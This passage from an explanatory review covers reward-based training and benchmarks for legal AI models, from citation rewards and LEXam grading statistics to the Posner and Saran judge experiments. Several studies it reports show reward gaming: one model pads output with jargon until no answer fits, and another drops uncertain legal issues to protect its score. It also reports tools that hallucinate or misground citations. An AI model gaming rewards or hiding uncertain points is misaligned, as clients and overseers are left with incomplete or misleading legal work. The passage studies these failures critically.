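The style score is the negative of the average of five deviations, one of which is for sentence length. The sentences here average 20 characters with a standard deviation of 5, while those in real judgments average 64.7 with a standard deviation of 45.3. The distance between the two pairs of numbers is about 60, and dividing it by the project's scaling factor of 26 gives a deviation of 2.31. If the other four deviations are each 1, the typical value for a real judgment, the average is 6.31/5, or 1.26, and the style score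 is -1.26.

If the answer instead named and quoted the repealed by-law, its statute score might rise to 0.9 and the element reward to 0.825, because the judge model has no source text showing the repeal.

The team used these scores to build preference pairs, trained a reward model for each aspect, and then used the reward models in a form of reinforcement learning called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). GRPO has the model write several answers to the same question and compares each reward with the group's average:

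$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward for answer $i$, and $A_i$ determines how strongly training raises or lowers that answer's probability. If four answers earn 1, 1, 0 and 0, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so $A_i$ is +1 for the first two and −1 for the last two. If all four earn the same reward, the model learns nothing from the question. Rubrics often produce such ties, which is one reason the team trained reward models that give finer scores.

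| Training of Qwen3-8B | Style (of 10) | Element (of 100) | Chain (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.08 | 57.78 | 53.55 |
| DPO | 5.21 | 58.13 | 54.47 |
| Instruction tuning | 7.32 | 60.62 | 55.99 |
| Instruction tuning, then GRPO with a simple rule | 8.43 | 60.86 | 55.29 |
| Instruction tuning, then GRPO with the reward model | 8.54 | 66.66 | 56.40 |

DPO improved style far more than it improved element or chain. Compared with instruction tuning alone, GRPO with the reward models added 1.22 points for style, 6.04 for element and 0.41 for chain. The style gain is partly circular, because half of the style test also compares textual features with those of real judgments.

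The element result is the strongest, because that test compares statutes, charges, sentences and amounts with known answers. The reward model also did much better on that test than the simple rule, which rewarded only correct final answers. GPT-4o scored the chain results, and the trained model's score for legal basis was 39.55, down from 42.10 before any training. Legal experts helped design the criteria, but no lawyer judged the trained models' answers.

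### LegalOne: from reciting statutes to drafting documents

*LegalOne* combines several kinds of reward in a fixed order. Its developers trained Qwen3 base models, which had no instruction tuning, in three stages.

**Continued pretraining** used about 100 billion tokens, 60% legal and 40% general. The team favoured recent documents and statutes still in force. To limit forgetting, they started with mostly text that the model already predicted well. Under their formula, this text falls from about 97% of the mix to 20% as the updates grow to full size.

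**Imitation of structured reasoning** came next. Judgments are written for professionals and often skip steps, so the team had a general model work through real cases in stages. To predict a judgment, for example, the model found the facts, identified the issues, retrieved the rules, applied them and drew a conclusion. Legal practitioners gave the model instructions, and it could search for statutes and precedents.

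A model then merged the stages into one argument and removed phrases such as "according to the reference materials". Training on the result taught LegalOne to reason without those materials. This suits users who supply no sources, but it also trains LegalOne to state the law from memory.

**Reinforcement learning** covered five tasks, from easy to hard:

| Task | Reward | Checkable? |
|---|---|---|
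| Recite a statute | Word overlap with the official text | Yes |
| List the provisions that apply to some facts | F1 score against the correct list | Yes |
| Answer a question about a case with 16 options | 1 for the right option, otherwise 0 | Yes |
| Predict a judgment | A judge model compares it with the real one | Partly |
| Draft an indictment, pleading or judgment | A trained model applies a rubric | No |

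If three provisions apply and the model lists four, two of them correct, its precision is 2/4, its recall is 2/3 and its F1 score is 0.57. A provision counts as correct if its word overlap with the right one exceeds 0.5, so an old version of an amended statute could easily pass. With the 16 options, a random guess has about a 6% chance of being right. For sentences and fines, the prediction must be within 10% of the real figure, so if the court imposed 20 months, any prediction from 18 to 22 months earns the reward.

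The team tested each stage on JEC-QA, a set of multiple-choice questions from China's national legal exam:

| Training | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction tuning only | 26.3 | 46.0 | 52.6 |
| Continued pretraining first | 39.8 | 53.8 | 56.4 |
| Reinforcement learning as well | 41.2 | 55.7 | 62.4 |

Continued pretraining helped the smallest model most, and reinforcement learning helped the largest most. But the exam resembles the third training task and scores only the chosen option. The developers illustrate the model's reasoning with one criminal case about online gambling and do not report that lawyers assessed its arguments. They also don't test the five rewards separately, so the results don't show which ones mattered.

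Reinforcement learning on legal tasks also raised the 8B model's score on a set of mathematics problems from 65.6 to 73.2. The developers attribute this to logical skills that law and mathematics share. If they are right, some of the gain on legal exams may come from better general problem-solving.

### Rewarding citations in Thai law

Citations are one of the easiest parts of a legal answer to check. Akarajaradwong, Chaksangchaichot and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train models to answer questions from retrieved sections of Thai law in *Aligning LLMs for Thai Legal Question Answering with Efficient Semantic-Similarity Rewards*. An answer earned nothing if it had the wrong format or cited a section outside the retrieved documents. Otherwise it earned points for citing the right sections.

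The team compared two ways of rewarding the rest of the answer. In one, a 72-billion-parameter judge model checked whether the answer covered the reference answer and whether the two contradicted each other. In the other, a small model measured how similar the two texts were in meaning. Training took 264 GPU-hours (about $216) with the judge and 104 (about $85) with the similarity measure.

These are the results for one 7-billion-parameter model, OpenThaiGPT, on questions about the same financial laws as its training data:

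| Reward | Citation F1 | Coverage | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 0.43 | 0.56 | 0.82 |
| Citations only | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.80 |
| Citations and similarity | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| Citations and judge model | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.87 |

Rewarding citations alone improved the citations by 56% but made the answers slightly worse. Adding a reward for the answer improved both. GPT-4o scored coverage and consistency, as in a benchmark where it had agreed well with legal experts.

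Results were much weaker on rulings from the Thai tax authority, which require several steps of reasoning. The similarity reward lowered coverage from 0.34 to 0.25, while the judge model raised it only to 0.37. The search system was part of the problem because it found so few of the right sections that even a perfect model could have reached a citation F1 of only 0.48.

One question was whether a state agency had to pay stamp duty on a research funding agreement. Reaching the correct answer takes two steps: classifying the agreement as a contract for work, which makes it taxable, and then finding that the agency's commercial activities rule out an exemption. The model trained with the similarity reward skipped the classification and answered that the agency was exempt. The model trained with the judge got both steps right. Similarity is a poor measure of correctness here because an answer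 with "exempt" can be almost identical to one with "not exempt".

Rewarding citations without checking them is worse still. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) deliberately rewarded Qwen3-8B only for citations, legal jargon and length. Its accuracy on 320 yes-or-no legal questions fell from 50% to 7%, mainly because the share of responses with a usable answer fell from 90% to 11%. The model wrote until it reached the 256-token limit, leaving no room for the answer at the end. A higher limit might have saved some answers, but the reward did not depend on including one. Every case name the researchers extracted from a sample of its output had a plausible form, so detecting invented ones would have required checking a case database.

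### Rewarding the argument as well as the answer

Some teams have added a reward for the reasoning itself, but its weight can be very small. Cai, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Unilaw-R1*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on Chinese exam questions with this reward:

$$R = 0.9\,R_{\text{answer}} + 0.1\,R_{\text{format}} + 0.1\,R_{\text{legal}}$$

The answer and format each score 0 or 1, and a judge model scores the reasoning 0, 1 or 2 for legal validity. A correct, well-formatted answer whose reasoning scores 0 receives 1.0, while a wrong answer whose reasoning scores 2 receives at most 0.3.

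Instruction tuning raised average accuracy on three benchmarks from 46.6% to 48.0%, and reinforcement learning raised it to 50.4%. The published figure of 53.2% also depends on other AI agents reviewing and revising the model's answers during use. The legal-validity reward improved accuracy and sped up training, but Cai and colleagues acknowledge they did not evaluate the model's step-by-step reasoning.

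In *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics*, Lee, On and colleagues (2025) used a model to turn 24,406 Korean judgments into rubrics that list each issue, the parties' arguments and the court's conclusion. In a life insurance dispute, for example, the issues include whether the death was sudden, accidental and externally caused. An answer gets 5 points for the right final order and up to 5 for its reasoning, with up to 2 for mentioning the issues and up to 3 for resolving them as the court did.

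Two groups of lawyers who applied the rubrics to 44 answers reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.87, much higher than in most of the annotation studies described earlier. Their task was easier because they only had to compare an answer with conclusions the court had already reached. A well-argued answer that disagrees with the court therefore loses points.

Training a 4-billion-parameter model on this score made its final orders and its conclusions on issues more accurate, but the model mentioned fewer issues. An answer loses no points directly for raising an issue and getting it wrong, but Lee and colleagues suggest that it is penalised indirectly, because a mistake on one issue often leads to the wrong final order, which loses 5 points. The model therefore learned to leave out uncertain issues. This is a serious fault in legal advice, since a client needs to know about the issues that could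 go either way. Retrieving relevant statutes and cases, by contrast, improved all three parts of the score.

Adding more rewards does not reliably help. *Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs* tested a main reward for correct results together with six others, including ones for format, style, citing real statutes and consistency between statute and conclusion. The model averaged 0.7667 before reinforcement learning, 0.7684 with the main reward alone and 0.7671 with all seven at once. It reached 0.7786 when the team used the extra rewards one at a time, dropped each when it stopped helping, and returned to the best saved version of the model. In a separate comparison, Gemini judged the fully trained model's reasoning more factually correct than that of the much larger DeepSeek-R1 in 64% of cases, up from 16% for the untrained model. The full training also included instruction tuning on millions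 of worked examples, so this gain is not due to the rewards alone.

### Which legal tasks have checkable answers

A program can check a legal answer when a statute, court or examiner has already fixed the result in a form that is easy to compare:

| Task | What a program can check | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Recite a statute | The official wording | Whether the text is still in force |
| Find the governing provisions | The list of provisions | Why they apply |
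| Answer an exam question | The chosen option | The argument for it |
| Calculate tax or damages | The amount | Whether the model used the right rule |
| Predict a prison sentence | The court's figure | Other sentences the law allows |
| Draft a pleading | Required parts and format | Whether the argument is sound |
| Apply a standard such as "unreasonable disturbance" | The result in a decided case | How to weigh the circumstances |
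| Distinguish a precedent | Whether the cited case exists | Whether the difference between the cases matters |

Researchers often choose tasks whose answers are easier to check. Lee and colleagues, for example, left out judgments in which the final order depended on the judge's discretion, such as the length of a prison term.

*Closing the Loop* (2026) proposes to extend checking by training models to translate law into formal code. A program would test the code against examples from legal commentary, and the results would determine the reward. This could work well for tax thresholds and deadlines, where the rule fixes the answer. It would help less with the by-law on vehicles in the park because, as Hart pointed out, logic alone can't settle what counts as a vehicle.

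## What legal benchmarks measure, and how models do on them

Developers usually report the results of legal training as scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with a method for marking the answers. A lawyer relying on a score needs to know what it measures, because 80% may reflect how often a model chose the right label, how closely its essays resembled a professor's, or how many of its citations were sound.

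### LegalBench: short tasks with fixed answers

*LegalBench* (Guha, Nyarko and colleagues, 2023) contains 162 tasks from 36 sources. Lawyers and legal scholars contributed many of them, choosing to test skills they considered useful or interesting. Four of the six task types follow the steps American law students learn for answering a problem: spot the issue, recall the rule, apply it to the facts and reach a conclusion. The other two cover reading legal documents and analysing arguments.

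| Type | Sample question | Tasks | GPT-4 in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issue-spotting | Does this forum post raise a question about public benefits? | 17 | 82.9 |
| Rule-recall | What are the four requirements for certifying a class action? | 5 | 59.2 |
| Rule-conclusion | Alice sells Bob her bike for $50. Does the code on sales of goods govern the contract, or the common law? | 12 | 89.9 |
| Rule-application | The same questions, with an explanation | The same 12 | 82.2 |
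| Interpretation | Does this clause let one party audit the other's records? | 118 | 75.2 |
| Rhetorical understanding | Does this sentence from a judgment define a term? | 10 | 79.4 |

More than two-thirds of LegalBench's tasks are yes-or-no questions, and most concern contracts or corporate law. Guha and colleagues included only questions with an objectively correct answer, leaving out those on which "reasonable minds may differ". That rule would exclude the case of the man in the motorised wheelchair but allow a question about whether a car is a vehicle.

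GPT-4's scores on the five task types other than rule-application average about 77, weighted by the number of tasks. In the 2026 tests by Chen and colleagues described earlier, Qwen3.5, Thomson and Snowdon scored between 78.8 and 82.8. The prompts may have differed, but this is a small gain over three years in which models improved greatly at most other things. Some of the remaining errors may come from the answer key or required format rather than the models.

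LegalBench also seems to have little value left for ranking strong models. Snowdon scored half a point higher than Thomson on it, despite doing much worse at legal research. The benchmark is still useful for checking a small or newly trained model, and its individual tasks can help a firm that needs the specific skill a task tests, such as finding audit clauses.

### Right answers with wrong reasons

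For the rule-application tasks, a person with legal training marked each explanation for correctness and analysis. An explanation was correct if it had no errors of law, fact, logic or arithmetic. It contained analysis if it showed how the facts led to the result. For a contract involving a bike, the explanation "The code governs the contract because the code governs goods" is correct but has no analysis, because it leaves out that a bike is a good.

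| Model, 2023 | Right conclusion | Explanation without errors | Explanation with analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 89.9 | 82.2 | 79.7 |
| Claude 1 | 79.5 | 61.4 | 59.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 78.0 | 58.5 | 44.2 |

The columns are not exactly comparable, because the team scored conclusions and explanations differently and marked only a sample of explanations for some tasks. Even so, GPT-3.5 and Claude 1 reached the right conclusion far more often than they explained it without an error.

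In one question, Sophia from Nebraska sues Ava from Washington for $34,000. A federal court can hear such a case only if the parties come from different states and the claim exceeds $75,000. GPT-3.5 correctly answered that the court had no jurisdiction, because the claim was too small. But it also wrote that the parties failed the other condition "because Sophia and Ava are both from different states", when being from different states is what meets that condition. With a claim of $100,000, the same mistake would have produced the wrong answer.

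Today's models would probably get this example right, but the scoring is still weak because a program that checks only the final label would give GPT-3.5 full marks.

### LEXam: long answers marked by models

Long answers show more of the reasoning but are harder to mark. *LEXam* (Fan, Ni and colleagues, 2025) collects 340 exams from 116 law courses at the University of Zurich. It has 2,841 open questions, with reference answers written by the professors, and 4,696 multiple-choice questions.

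One open question concerns a contract between A and B, who live in Switzerland, and C, who lives in France. The contract sends any dispute to "arbitration in Switzerland or by French courts". B wants to start arbitration against A, and the student must decide whether Switzerland's statute on international private law governs the clause's validity. The statute applies only if at least one party lives outside Switzerland. According to the professor's answer, Switzerland's highest court counts only the parties to the proceedings, A and B, so the statute does not apply. The professor adds that this view is disputed, and that the clause may fail anyway because it names a country rather than a particular place.

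In the published example, the model answered that the statute does apply and relied on the wrong article. It did not discuss where the parties live. A judge model scored the answer 0.2 out of 1.

Three models (GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-32B) mark every answer against the professor's answer, and the lowest of the three marks becomes the score. This reduces the effect of a lenient model. GPT-4o's marks were on average 1.19 points out of 10 higher than human experts' marks.

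The judges must penalise any point that is not in the professor's answer unless they are certain it is correct and relevant. An original argument can therefore lose marks, although the professor sometimes indicates that either conclusion is acceptable.

GPT-5 scored highest on the open questions, at 70.2, followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro (67.4) and Claude Sonnet 3.7 (62.9), all models from 2025. In multiple-choice results that the team added in early 2026, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each got about 52% right with 16 options, compared with 6% for random guessing. All five models are now several versions old, so the scores do not show what the best current models can do.

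The number of answer options greatly affects accuracy. Each multiple-choice question lists several legal statements, and the options are combinations of them. When only the number of options was changed on 385 questions with five statements each, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell from 68.6% with 4 options to 35.6% with 32.

Five true-or-false statements have 32 possible combinations, so with 32 options the model has to judge all five correctly. If its errors were independent, a score of 35.6% would correspond to about 81% accuracy on each statement, since $0.81^5$ is about 0.35. With only four options, a model can often rule out the wrong combinations without knowing the law on every statement.

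Fan and colleagues also gave 30 of the four-option questions to two people. A bachelor's student in law got 60% and a jurist with doctoral-level training got 80%. GPT-5 scored 62.7% on the full four-option set, but two people and 30 questions are too few for a reliable comparison.

### What a kappa of 0.49 implies about small differences

To check the judge models, three Swiss lawyers on the team independently marked the same 50 answers from 0 to 10. Two lawyers' marks for the same answer differed by 1.95 points on average. Their weighted kappa was 0.49:

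$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\text{average squared difference observed}}{\text{average squared difference expected by chance}}$$

Squaring makes a four-point difference count 16 times as much as a one-point difference. A kappa of 0.49 means the squared differences were about half as large as they would have been if the lawyers' marks had been unrelated. The correlation between their marks was higher, at 0.70, because a constant difference in strictness lowers kappa but not correlation. If one lawyer marks three answers 8, 6 and 4 and another marks them 6, 4 and 2, the correlation is perfect.

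For a single answer, then, a difference of one or two points means little, because another lawyer could easily have reversed it. Averaging over many answers helps. If each lawyer's errors are independent and follow a bell curve, an average difference of 1.95 corresponds to a typical error of about 1.7 points, or 17 on a 100-point scale. When two models each answer $n$ questions, the typical error in the difference between their average scores is then:

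$$17 \times \sqrt{2/n}$$

With 50 questions this is 3.4 points, so marking errors alone could easily produce a lead of five or six points. With the 2,541 open questions that LEXam uses for testing, it is about half a point. Choosing different questions would add uncertainty, especially in a small test.

But averaging removes only random errors. If a judge prefers a certain style, that preference affects every answer, and more questions will not cancel it. The three judge models disagreed about which of the two best models was better:

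| Judge | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 78.1 | 82.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 76.5 | 74.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 77.6 | 75.7 |
| Lowest of the three marks | 70.2 | 67.4 |

GPT-5's 2.8-point lead is much larger than the random error, but the order reverses if GPT-4o is the only judge. A difference of this size on LEXam is not a good enough reason for a law firm to buy one model over another.

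Fan and colleagues conclude that their three judge models can replace human experts. They compared each lawyer's marks with the average of the other two lawyers' marks, and the models' combined mark was closer to that average than the lawyer's was in 34 to 37 of the 50 cases. Beating a lawyer on this test is a modest standard because the lawyers disagreed so much. A program that gave every answer 3 out of 10 would have been closer than the lawyer in about half of the comparisons, though the judge models clearly did better than that.

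### Exams in the training data, and the law of a few countries

The LEXam team downloaded the exams from a public website, so developers may have trained their models on them. Guha and colleagues acknowledge the same possibility for LegalBench. A model that has seen a question with its answer can answer it correctly without reasoning through it.

Models score lower on LEXam's more recent exams, especially those from 2019 onwards. Fan and colleagues suggest that the newer exams may be harder, and note that the mix of courses changed from year to year. Models may also have memorised more of the older exams, which have had longer to spread online. The results can't separate these explanations. Testing models on exams written after their training ended would be more informative.

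Another problem with old exams is that the law may have changed since the professor wrote the answer. Fan and colleagues acknowledge this and record each exam's year, but a model that correctly applies an amended statute could still lose marks.

The benchmarks also cover few legal systems. LegalBench is in English and mostly American. About 63% of LEXam's open test questions concern Swiss law, and models generally did worse on those than on questions about international law or legal theory. Models also did worse in German than in English, although the German questions are not translations of the English ones and may be harder. A high LegalBench score is therefore weak evidence that a model can advise clients on Swiss law.

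### Research tools and their citations

Neither benchmark requires a model to find its own sources, which is much of what lawyers do. In 2024, the main legal research companies advertised tools that searched their databases before answering, and LexisNexis promised "hallucination-free" linked citations. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, tested these products with 202 questions about American law. They registered the questions with the Open Science Foundation before running the tests, so they couldn't pick questions the tools happened to get wrong.

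They checked whether each answer was correct and, if so, whether its citations supported it. For the question of whether the US Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage, the labels work like this:

| Answer | Label | Counted as |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, citing *Obergefell v. Hodges*, which established the right | Correct and grounded | Accurate |
| Yes, citing *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning | Misgrounded | Hallucination |
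| Yes, with no citation | Ungrounded | Incomplete |
| No | Incorrect | Hallucination |
| The tool declines to answer | Refusal | Incomplete |

This definition of hallucination is broader than the one the companies use. LexisNexis's promise could be true in the narrow sense that every link led to a real document, even if that document contradicted the answer.

The results from March to May 2024 were:

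| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | About 17% |

GPT-4, which had no search system, hallucinated more often than any of the three. A fourth person relabeled 48 of the answers and agreed with the original label 85% of the time (kappa 0.77). Agreement was probably higher than in LEXam because the markers chose between three defined labels instead of giving a mark out of ten.

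Westlaw's answers were also the longest, averaging 350 words compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI, and an answer counted as a hallucination if it contained a single error. If errors occurred at the same rate per word, answers 1.6 times as long would raise a 17% hallucination rate to about 26%. Length therefore probably explains only part of Westlaw's 33% rate.

Many of the errors involved legal authority. Lexis+ AI presented a California precedent as good law while citing the case that had overruled it. Westlaw's tool answered that a Nebraska court had reversed a US Supreme Court decision on federal law, which no state court can do. In other answers, it reported the losing side's argument as the court's ruling.

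Westlaw's tool also repeated propositions from overruled cases without citing a source. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the system wrote the statement and then suppressed the citation because Westlaw had flagged the case as bad law. If so, the claims most likely to be false were the hardest to check, because the system removed the flagged citation but kept the statement.

These rates are out of date, since the companies have replaced or updated the products. The most relevant later test is *VLAIR* (2025), published that October by Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI systems. It covered only legal research. An earlier Vals report, from February 2025, covered tasks such as summarising documents and marking up contracts, according to LawNext's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025).

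Law firms wrote 200 questions on American law for a benchmark run by Vals, which later dropped one because of an error. Three legal AI products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage), ChatGPT and a group of lawyers working without generative AI answered the questions in July 2025. Lawyers and law librarians marked the answers without knowing who had produced them. Accuracy counted for 50% of the score, the quality of the sources for 40%, and presentation for 10%.

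The AI products scored between 74% and 78%, and the lawyers scored 69%. ChatGPT matched the legal products' average accuracy of 80%, but the legal products scored 6 points higher on sources. As with Thomson and its rivals, access to a good legal database seems to have improved citations more than answers.

The lawyers' lower score does not show that they were worse at research. Vals AI notes that their answers were shorter and may have left out points in the law firms' reference answers. They also had fewer scores of zero. Nobody could ask a follow-up question, and the instructions named the jurisdiction to search, which removed part of the work. On the 14 questions involving more than one jurisdiction, scores averaged 14 points lower, though ChatGPT's did not fall.

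The AI results may also look better than they should because Vals lets companies withdraw before publication. Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reports that at least one major vendor took part and then kept its results private. The published results include none of the tools that Magesh and colleagues tested, so comparing the two studies can't show how much those tools improved.

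Newer tests, such as the 2026 factuality test on which Thomson scored 0.83, check citations claim by claim. Unlike that test, the 2024 study by Magesh and colleagues also counted a citation as bad if the source did not govern the question.

An answer could get a perfect citation score and still be poorly argued. For example, it could tell the man in the motorised wheelchair that he must pay the fine, citing the by-law and the scooter ruling and describing both accurately. This would still be poor legal work if the answer never considered whether a court could distinguish the scooter ruling.

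### Missing facts and drafting errors

Exam questions normally contain every fact needed for an answer, but clients often leave out important facts because they don't know which ones matter. Chen and colleagues test whether models can identify missing facts before trying to answer, using 144 legal questions that each lack between one and six facts. In one, a goat has injured two farmhands, but the question omits which state's law applies and who owns the goat.

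The score combines precision $P$, the share of the facts the model asks for that really are missing, with recall $R$, the share of the missing facts that it finds:

$$F_2 = \frac{5PR}{4P + R}$$

A model that asks only about the state has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5, for a score of 0.56. A model that asks about the state, the owner and two irrelevant details has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, for a score of 0.83. The formula scores the second model higher because an unnecessary question usually harms a client less than a missed fact.

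Other tests suggest that models often decide cases without enough information. *Learning When Not to Decide* (2026) gave models eligibility cases, some complete and some missing up to four critical facts. The models did reasonably well on the complete cases, but almost all fell below 35% accuracy when facts were missing. Claude Sonnet 4.5 identified only 7% of the cases with one missing fact as incomplete. It declared the person ineligible in 94 of the 139 incomplete cases, although none contained a disqualifying fact. GPT-5.2, the best unmodified model, identified 70% of the cases with four missing facts as incomplete, but it still decided most of the incomplete cases overall.

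*DLawBench* (2026) tests models in simulated consultations under Chinese and American law, in which they can question the client before writing a memo. GLM-5.1's memos mentioned 77% of the relevant facts, but the model scored 36% for asking the right follow-up questions and 33% for resolving the legal issues.

Some training may make this problem worse. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) cites research in which training for better reasoning reduced models' ability to hold back from answering by 24% on average. That research was not specific to law, but the result is plausible for legal models too, because a model trained only on questions with an answer in the key is never rewarded for replying that the facts are insufficient. Benchmarks can encourage the same behavior. LEXam's prompt, for example, tells models to write authoritatively and without disclaimers, though it does ask them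 to point out when the text of a case is missing.

Lawyers also need to catch errors in a finished draft. *Better Call CLAUSE* (2025) tests whether models can find faults in contracts and bases its categories of fault on real disputes. In one dispute, a contract gave a party "fifteen (30)" days to fix a breach. In another, two agreements between the same parties had conflicting terms on how to resolve disputes. Chen and colleagues test for final drafting errors with ContractScrub, which has 44 contracts.

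A careful reader can spot a mismatch like "fifteen (30)" without legal training, and a program can easily check whether a model flagged it. Deciding which number should apply is harder because the answer may not be in the contract. A lawyer has to ask what the parties agreed or, if they now dispute it, find the rule a court would use to interpret the clause.

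## Models in the judge's place: the Posner and Saran experiments

A benchmark shows whether a model's answer matches a key, but rarely what the answer depended on. Experiments on judges test what a decision depends on by giving many people the same case with one detail varied. If a legally irrelevant detail changes the outcome, something other than the law has affected the decision. Eric Posner, a law professor at the University of Chicago, and Shivam Saran reran two of these experiments with language models in place of judges.

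### The war-crimes appeal

*Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2026) used a case that Spamann and Klöhn had given first to 31 US federal judges and later to 91 law students. The case closely follows the prosecution of Momčilo Perišić, the head of the Yugoslav army's general staff. An international tribunal convicted him in 2011 of aiding and abetting war crimes by supporting a Serb force. Its appeals chamber reversed the conviction in 2013 because it held that prosecutors had to prove he had "specifically directed" his support towards the crimes. Participants decided whether to affirm or reverse a similar conviction.

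Spamann and Klöhn varied the precedent and the defendant. Some participants received an earlier ruling that specific direction is unnecessary, which supports affirming, and others received a ruling that it is required, which supports reversing. The precedent was persuasive rather than binding, so a judge could lawfully depart from it. The defendant was either a Croat who regretted the violence and later helped lead a reconciliation commission, or a Serb who ridiculed the tribunal.

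GPT-4o decided each of the four versions 25 times. The trial judgment was too long for it, so it worked from summaries of the judgment and the precedent that it had written itself. These are the shares of decisions that affirmed the conviction, calculated from the differences and regression results in the paper:

| Precedent supports | Defendant | GPT-4o | Students | Judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
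| Affirming | Sympathetic | 100% | 91% | 40% |
| Affirming | Unsympathetic | 96% | 92% | 100% |
| Reversing | Sympathetic | 80% | 60% | 83% |
| Reversing | Unsympathetic | 72% | 61% | 88% |

Posner and Saran conclude that GPT-4o behaved like the students. Both responded to the precedent and ignored the defendant's character, while the judges did the opposite. In the terms introduced earlier, the model and the students were formalists and the judges were realists.

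The figures support a weaker version of this. GPT-4o still affirmed 76% of convictions when the precedent supported reversal, so the precedent influenced it but often did not decide the case. It may have been biased towards affirming, since appeal courts affirm most decisions. The evidence about the judges is also limited, because almost all of their response to sympathy is in the first two rows, which cover only about half of the 31 judges.

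None of the written explanations mentioned sympathy, even those by judges whom it seems to have influenced. GPT-4o cited precedent in 99% of its explanations, and the judges did so in 61% of theirs. A model trained on published opinions learns the reasons judges give, which may differ from what influenced their decisions.

### Attempts to make GPT-4o decide like a judge

Posner and Saran then tried to prompt GPT-4o to decide more like the judges. When they asked it how 25 judges would vote, it predicted that 17 or 18 would affirm, whichever version of the case it read. When they told it to consider sympathy because real judges often do, it mentioned the defendant's efforts at reconciliation but dismissed them as irrelevant.

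Posner and Saran also gave GPT-4o Lon Fuller's story of five fictional judges who disagree about whether trapped cave explorers committed murder by killing and eating a companion. GPT-4o predicted that these judges would split over the war-crimes appeal too. But when they told it to apply each judge's philosophy itself, it affirmed every time. Its "realist" opinion used policy arguments to explain why the existing precedent was good.

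GPT-4o showed a sympathy effect under only one prompt, which asked it to assess the trial judgment as a legal scholar. It then agreed with the conviction more often when the defendant was sympathetic. Posner and Saran count this as making the model more like the judges, but the effect they describe is the opposite of the judges', who were harder on the unsympathetic defendant.

Newer models gave mixed results. Gemini 3 Pro responded to precedent but not to sympathy. Llama 4 Scout responded to both, and GPT-4.1's results varied with the setting that controls randomness. In 12 of the 14 further runs, the results were closer to the students' than to the judges'.

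The paper suggests that some newer models showed sympathy effects because they could read the full documents, whereas GPT-4o's summaries had probably removed the subtle cues. This seems unlikely, because the cues were only in the agreed facts and the briefs, and GPT-4o received both word for word.

### A car accident and $750,000

In *Silicon Formalism*, accepted for publication in October 2026, Posner and Saran (2026) used a case closer to a judge's ordinary work than a war-crimes appeal. It concerned a road accident, and Klerman and Spamann had already given it to 61 US federal judges. Beatrice Parker was badly injured while her friend Gary Rodgers was driving. A court had already set her damages for pain, disfigurement and loss of enjoyment of life at $750,000. Kansas capped such damages at $250,000 and Nebraska had no cap, so the judge had to decide which state's law applied.

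Klerman and Spamann varied three details, which gives eight conditions:

- The court was in Wyoming or South Dakota.
- The accident happened in Kansas while both parties lived in Nebraska, or the reverse.
- Either Parker or Rodgers was the more sympathetic party. The details included jobs, such as paramedic or drug dealer.

In one condition, the court is in South Dakota, the accident happened in Kansas, both parties lived in Nebraska, and Rodgers is the sympathetic party. South Dakota uses a standard under which courts apply the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute. In earlier cases, South Dakota courts had chosen the state where both parties lived. Nebraska law therefore applies, and Rodgers owes the full $750,000, about half of it from his own pocket. A judge who felt sorry for him would prefer Kansas law, which would reduce the award by $500,000.

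In a Wyoming court, the same facts give the opposite result. Wyoming's rule is to apply the law of the place where the accident happened, so Kansas law would limit Parker to $250,000.

The table combines the two sympathy versions of each case. "Designated law" is the answer that Klerman and Spamann treated as legally correct.

| Court | Accident | Parties' home | Designated law | Award | Judges who chose it | GPT-5 |
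|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wyoming | Kansas | Nebraska | Kansas | $250,000 | 3 of 5 | 50 of 50 |
| Wyoming | Nebraska | Kansas | Nebraska | $750,000 | 7 of 8 | 50 of 50 |
| South Dakota | Kansas | Nebraska | Nebraska | $750,000 | 16 of 25 | 50 of 50 |
| South Dakota | Nebraska | Kansas | Kansas | $250,000 | 6 of 23 | 50 of 50 |

GPT-5 chose the designated law in all 200 runs, while the judges did so in 32 of 61 cases (52%). Sympathy had no statistically significant effect on either. The 200 runs are less informative than decisions from 200 separate judges would be, because they resemble asking one person the same questions repeatedly. Posner and Saran accept this and describe their aim as measuring the model's average response.

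The judges' choices barely depended on the designated law. They chose Nebraska law in 23 of the 33 cases where it was the designated answer (70%) and in 19 of the 28 where it was not (68%). One explanation is that they disliked the cap. The file describes Parker's injuries in gruesome detail, and the judges may have been unwilling to cut her award by two-thirds. Fourteen state supreme courts have struck down caps of this kind.

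Kansas's supreme court struck down its cap in 2019, after Klerman and Spamann had finished collecting their data. Posner and Saran gave GPT-5 the older materials and asked whether Kansas had a cap, and it said yes each time. Relying on the file is right in a hypothetical case, but in real litigation, relying on an outdated file would cost a plaintiff like Parker $500,000.

### What counted as an error

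Both research teams count any departure from the designated law as an error. This is reasonable in Wyoming, where the rule names one state, but in South Dakota it requires assuming that an open-ended standard has only one right answer.

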